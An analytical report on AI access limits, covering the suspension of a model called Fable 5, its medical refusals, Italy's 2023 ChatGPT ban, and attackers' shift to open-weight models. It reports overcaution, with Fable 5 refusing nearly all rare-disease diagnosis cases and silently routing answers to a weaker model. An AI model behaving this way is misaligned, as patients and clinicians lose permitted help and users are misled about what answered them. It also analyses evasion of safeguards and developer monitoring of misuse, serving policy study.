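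American businesses kept buying from Anthropic in the following weeks. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses payment records, found that 43.5% of US businesses paid the company in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the order slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June, which then recovered. Neither source separately covers foreign customers, who had the most reason to leave.

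### Reliance on American models

Many people said they would leave, or that others would. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant who expected companies and governments to explore models from Europe, Canada and China. The founder of Upstage, a South Korean AI company, said his country should become as self-reliant as possible. The think tank CEPA wrote that European and Asian customers "now look to other, less erratic sources".

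These are intentions and predictions, and several came from people with something to gain. A Korean AI company benefits if Korea buys Korean models. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that nobody could withdraw, and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day. None of these statements includes a count of contracts that a government or company cancelled because of the order. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would only have replaced one American supplier with another.

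Demand for Chinese models also has other causes. Gordon notes that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the order already came from Chinese companies. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. A company that switches to DeepSeek for the price may well mention the order as another reason, and no one could tell from its invoices which mattered more.

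The intentions still deserve weight even though nobody acted on them within a month, because large organisations take years to change suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the case with satellite navigation, where the United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. The possibility of losing access was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and for China to build one too. Commerce's right to reimpose the controls on Fable 5 creates the same kind of doubt, and any new suppliers could outlast the controls, as Turkey's drone makers did.

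Building a rival to GPS was expensive but feasible for several powers. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries could do the same with frontier AI, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind it. They recommend open-weight models as one form of insurance. A downloaded model keeps working whatever either government decides, but China could stop its companies from publishing the next one. Countries that rely on Chinese releases would then be stuck with an ageing model. This is a milder problem than a sudden shutdown, but it still leaves them dependent.

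The order plausibly drove some users to Chinese models, but this is unproven, and the measured switching was mainly to another Anthropic model. There is better evidence that the order made foreign governments want other suppliers, but whether they will change what they buy is still unknown.

### Whether the substitutes did any harm

None of these accounts describes an attack or accident involving a model that someone adopted because Fable 5 was unavailable. Extra harm is unlikely from users who moved to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic can monitor that model and cut off abusive customers. Anthropic also trusted Opus 4.8 to handle the requests that Fable 5's filter blocked.

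Open-weight models are the more serious concern. The best evidence on them is a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot released the model in July, too late for it to be a substitute during the suspension. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, Kimi K3 carried out a complete intrusion on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

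The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so these results do not show which model is more dangerous in ordinary use. An attacker who cannot get past Fable 5's safeguards may do more damage with a weaker model that complies. But such an attacker had no reason to wait for the suspension, since other open-weight models were already free to download. The people the order might have moved to GLM-5.2 were using Fable 5 for ordinary work, and few of them would have used either model to attack anyone.

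Any harm may instead have fallen on people who went without. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software lost it for two weeks, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners when Fable 5 returned. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety and took a tool away from defenders. Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, so few defenders can have come to depend on it. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed for longer as a result, or of the attacks that the order prevented.

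## Safeguards and access limits on AI models

The suspension of Fable 5 took a model away from everyone, but most limits are narrower. A company can keep a model running and make it refuse some questions, or sell it only to customers it has checked. A limit may harm patients if it leaves their doctor with a weaker model, but it partly succeeds if it does the same to an attacker.

### Medical questions that Fable 5 refused

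Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and distillation. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), if a question set off a filter, Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic had therefore picked the substitute and made the switch automatic. At first the distillation filter gave no notice, so people could get a weaker model's answers without knowing it, and had no reason to look for a better substitute. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and added the notice on 11 June.

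*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) compares four models on the same medical tests. In one test, the models had to name ten likely diagnoses from a list of symptoms for each of 1,122 rare disease cases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the cases. Opus 4.8, the older Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none. These three models ranked the right diagnosis first in 20.9% to 27.7% of cases and included it in their list of ten about half the time.

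Fable 5 also refused many questions on more ordinary tests, where the other models refused almost nothing.

| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5's score, counting refusals as wrong | Fable 5's score on questions it answered | Opus 4.8's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| Questions about research abstracts | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Specialist board exam | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
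| Rare diseases (right diagnosis first) | 99.4% | 0.4% | Too few answers | 27.4% |

A working fallback would have prevented most of this loss. Fable 5 refused 222 of the licensing exam's 1,273 questions, and the study's figures imply that each of the other three models got at least 179 of those right. Passing the refused questions to Opus 4.8 would therefore have raised the score from 79.7% to at least 93.8%.

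But Okonkwo and colleagues never observed the fallback. In all 1,945 refusals in their tests, Anthropic's system listed Fable 5 as the responding model, and every refusal of a rare disease case was empty. They used the interface Anthropic provides for other companies' software, so the fallback may have worked only in some settings, such as Anthropic's own apps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that one widely used index scored Fable 5 as a system with fallbacks.

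The filter also blocked much more than its purpose required. Anthropic said it targeted biology and chemistry that could help someone do serious harm, and reported that its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure and the study's could both be right, since few people ask an AI model about inherited metabolic disorders. When the researchers reworded the rare disease prompt more plainly, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 39.4% of the 104 it now answered, but this score can't be fairly compared with the other models' scores because 96 of the 104 cases came from two of the test's four collections.

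The harm to patients depends on what a doctor does after a refusal. Someone typing questions can open another model in a minute and get an answer about as good as any available before June. Hospital software that relies on Fable 5 alone would return nothing. Nobody has studied which case is more common. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has narrowed the filter since July, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test, so the refusal rates may be out of date.

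### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the ban at the end of the month, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment, tracking more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. Italian programmers' overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their work. Experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer of the problems users had reported.

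Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that ChatGPT was often wrong about code at the time and that beginners were less able to notice, which may explain why beginners did better without it. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

These results replaced a more alarming first version. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. That figure came from about 8,000 users and counted only new software releases, which only about 2.4% of those users published on an average day. Three other measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no employer or other organisation. The halving disappeared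 when researchers added more data, which is a good reason to be careful with any study of a few days, including those of Fable 5's suspension.

Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, as well as Claude and Google's Bard, but nobody measured how many people switched to them. The researchers did find signs of evasion. On the first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale. The average rise over the week was 21 points. One type of connection to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9%, while the ordinary type hardly changed.

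Searches do not measure use, so the number of people who got around the ban is unknown. Those who did still gave OpenAI their data, which the authority wanted to prevent, so evasion reduced the ban's benefit without adding a new harm. The authority may have gained more by using the ban as a threat, since OpenAI's changes applied to evaders too. This happened when ChatGPT was four months old. Programmers now rely on AI models much more, so a similar ban today could have quite different effects.

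### What attackers use instead

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to AI companies' models, so their customers are evading the limit, while attackers who download open-weight models are using a substitute.

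The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that their software gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but they were also easy to detect, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of those the agency had seen. Victims therefore face more attacks, but of a kind they already knew how to stop, which is roughly what one would expect if limits on the strongest models were working but attackers could still get weaker ones.

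Some evidence suggests that access limits delayed the rise in AI-powered cybercrime. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that restricted access had helped keep criminals from using AI, along with high costs and little reason to change their methods. Researchers told Axios that all three barriers were weakening, partly because open-weight models were approaching closed ones in cyber capability. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that, as late as September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of security fixes that software makers were issuing.

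However, better attack software and lower prices could have produced the same pattern without any limits. Many attackers may have started with an open-weight model because it was cheap, and never tried a closed one. Nobody has published how many switched because a closed model refused to help them, so the displacement rate is unknown.

The effect of switching on an attacker's chances is easier to estimate. In the British and American test on a simulated company network, the strongest closed models succeeded about 65% of the time and Kimi K3 10%, so relative harm is 0.65/0.10, or 6.5, and the break-even displacement rate is 650%. Even if every attacker switched, safeguards on the closed models would backfire only if attackers made more than 6.5 times as many attempts or did far more damage with each success.

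Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable ratio, and a simulated network has no staff watching it. But the gap was larger on harder tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a second part of the test, which used 41 recent flaws in software that web browsers rely on. The best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

The calculation assumes that the safeguards work. If they stop only half of attacks with the closed model, an attacker who stays with it still succeeds 32.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the alternative. Switching makes sense only once the safeguards stop about 85% of attacks, so an attacker switching for that reason suggests that the safeguards are fairly strong. Open-weight models are much less likely to refuse harmful requests. In an evaluation by the safety group SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the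 offensive cyber or potentially dangerous biology tasks, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports.

### How much time a limit can buy

A limit on a closed model can hold back attackers only until they can download something as good. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed ones. The gap is smaller on general benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

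The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
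| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General benchmark scores | 3 months |

The two cyber estimates use different tests and different open-weight models, so the later one doesn't show that the gap has widened again. All of these methods also depend on benchmarks, which may overstate the abilities of a model trained to do well on them.

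Suppose the lag is *L* months and a limit starts *t* months after a closed model comes out. The limit then buys at most

*L* − *t*

months. With a cyber lag of 6.5 months, a filter that is in place from the first day can buy six and a half months, and a government that withdraws a model after three months can gain only three and a half. It may gain less, because another company might release an equally capable closed model with weaker safeguards before any open-weight model catches up.

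Some critics conclude from this that limits are hardly worth having. Lawfare, for example, argued in June that open-weight models were already very useful for several kinds of attack, and agreed with those who said that "the genie is out of the bottle". But if companies put effective limits on every new closed model, attackers would always be about half a year behind the people who have access to it. Attackers and the tools for stopping them would both keep getting more capable. Whether half a year is enough depends on how quickly defenders act.

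Half a year is a long time for defenders if they use it to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes to everyone who uses the software. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on flaws in Firefox after Firefox's developers had published fixes but before users had received them. Each attack cost about $1,000. AISI has warned that as the lag between open-weight and frontier models shrinks, defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

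Limits may also lengthen the lag. If developers of open-weight models learn partly by distilling closed ones, a filter against distillation delays both them and the attackers who wait for their models. No one has measured this effect. The average lag is not a reliable guide to any one model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so with a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would have followed in October or November. If Mythos was an unusually large advance, as Anthropic said, others could need longer to match it.

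### Misuse that nobody monitors

When attackers use a closed model, its developer can see what they ask and close their accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its programming tool to spy on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and that a few intrusions succeeded. Anthropic published an account of the campaign two months later. If the group had used a downloaded model, the developer could not have noticed them or told other organisations what to look for.

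When attackers switch to an open-weight model, the developer can no longer close their accounts, and this loss could outweigh the benefit of pushing them to a weaker tool. Suppose an attacker targets 30 organisations and succeeds at the rates found in the Kimi K3 test. With the open-weight model, nobody interrupts the campaign and three attacks succeed. With a closed model that doesn't refuse, 65% of attacks succeed until the developer closes the account.

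| Organisations attacked before the account closes | Successes with the closed model | Successes with the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 30 | 19.5 | 3 |

Driving the attacker away does more harm than letting them stay only if the developer would have caught them within the first four organisations. Anthropic seems to have been slower than that in 2025, although its monitoring may have improved. The table also leaves out what the developer learns from one attacker that helps it stop the next. The closed model's advantage in the table shrinks as open-weight models catch up. If the open-weight model succeeded 40% of the time, 12 attacks would succeed, and letting the attacker stay would do less harm even if the developer took until the 18th organisation to catch them.

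As attackers move to other models, developers' misuse reports become less informative. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being seen. A fall in the number of accounts Anthropic bans could therefore mean that there are fewer attackers or that they have gone elsewhere.

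Use of open-weight models can sometimes be monitored. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a lot of expensive hardware, so many users will rent it from a hosting company that could monitor them. Resold access to closed models is easier to monitor because every request reaches the developer's computers, even if the account is under a false name. Developers can look for accounts that behave like resellers and close them.

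Governments could also try to restrict the substitute, open-weight models. Mozilla, which supports open models, reports that Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could slow future American releases, but most leading open-weight models come from China.

### Releases limited to vetted defenders

A company can also use the lag to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It called the program Project Glasswing and also provided money and free use of its models for security work. Anthropic reported that an early version of the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

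People outside the group can benefit from Mythos without using it. When a browser maker uses it to fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected, including small charities. But if a hospital wrote its own appointment system, that system stays unprotected unless somebody examines it. Being left out therefore mainly harms organisations with unusual or home-made software, which often have few security staff.

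Those organisations can use a public model, though its filters may block security questions that look like an attacker's. They can also hire human testers or run an open-weight model that doesn't refuse such questions. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used one called GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web. A defender using an open-weight model adds no danger, because network owners don't want to damage their own networks. But the model will miss flaws that a stronger one would find. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 less capable at cyber tasks than public closed models such as Opus 4.8.

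The Stimson Center article makes the main case against limited releases, arguing that they give a few companies and government agencies too much power and draw attention and money away from repairing weak systems. Finding flaws faster is of little use if nobody has time to fix them, and the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the main US agency for civilian cyber defence. The article also cites an estimate that open-weight models are six to nine months behind, so any advantage will be brief. However, it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The objection about money is an objection to how governments spend it, since a company can limit a release while a government pays for repairs.

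The evidence that open-weight models have caught up is also weakest for discovering and exploiting security flaws, the skill that Glasswing was meant to control. Lawfare cites an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, did about as well on structured security tasks as closed models one or two months older, but was worse at this skill. If that is still true, vetted defenders have a real advantage in the skill that matters most, at least for a few months.

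It is hard to tell how much software makers have done with their access to better models. They issued fixes at a record rate over the summer, which is consistent with AI helping them find flaws, but they could have found many of those flaws with public models. An official at the NCSC warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker can let a model try things and accept that some will fail, while a company that lets even a better model change its own network risks breaking something its customers depend on.
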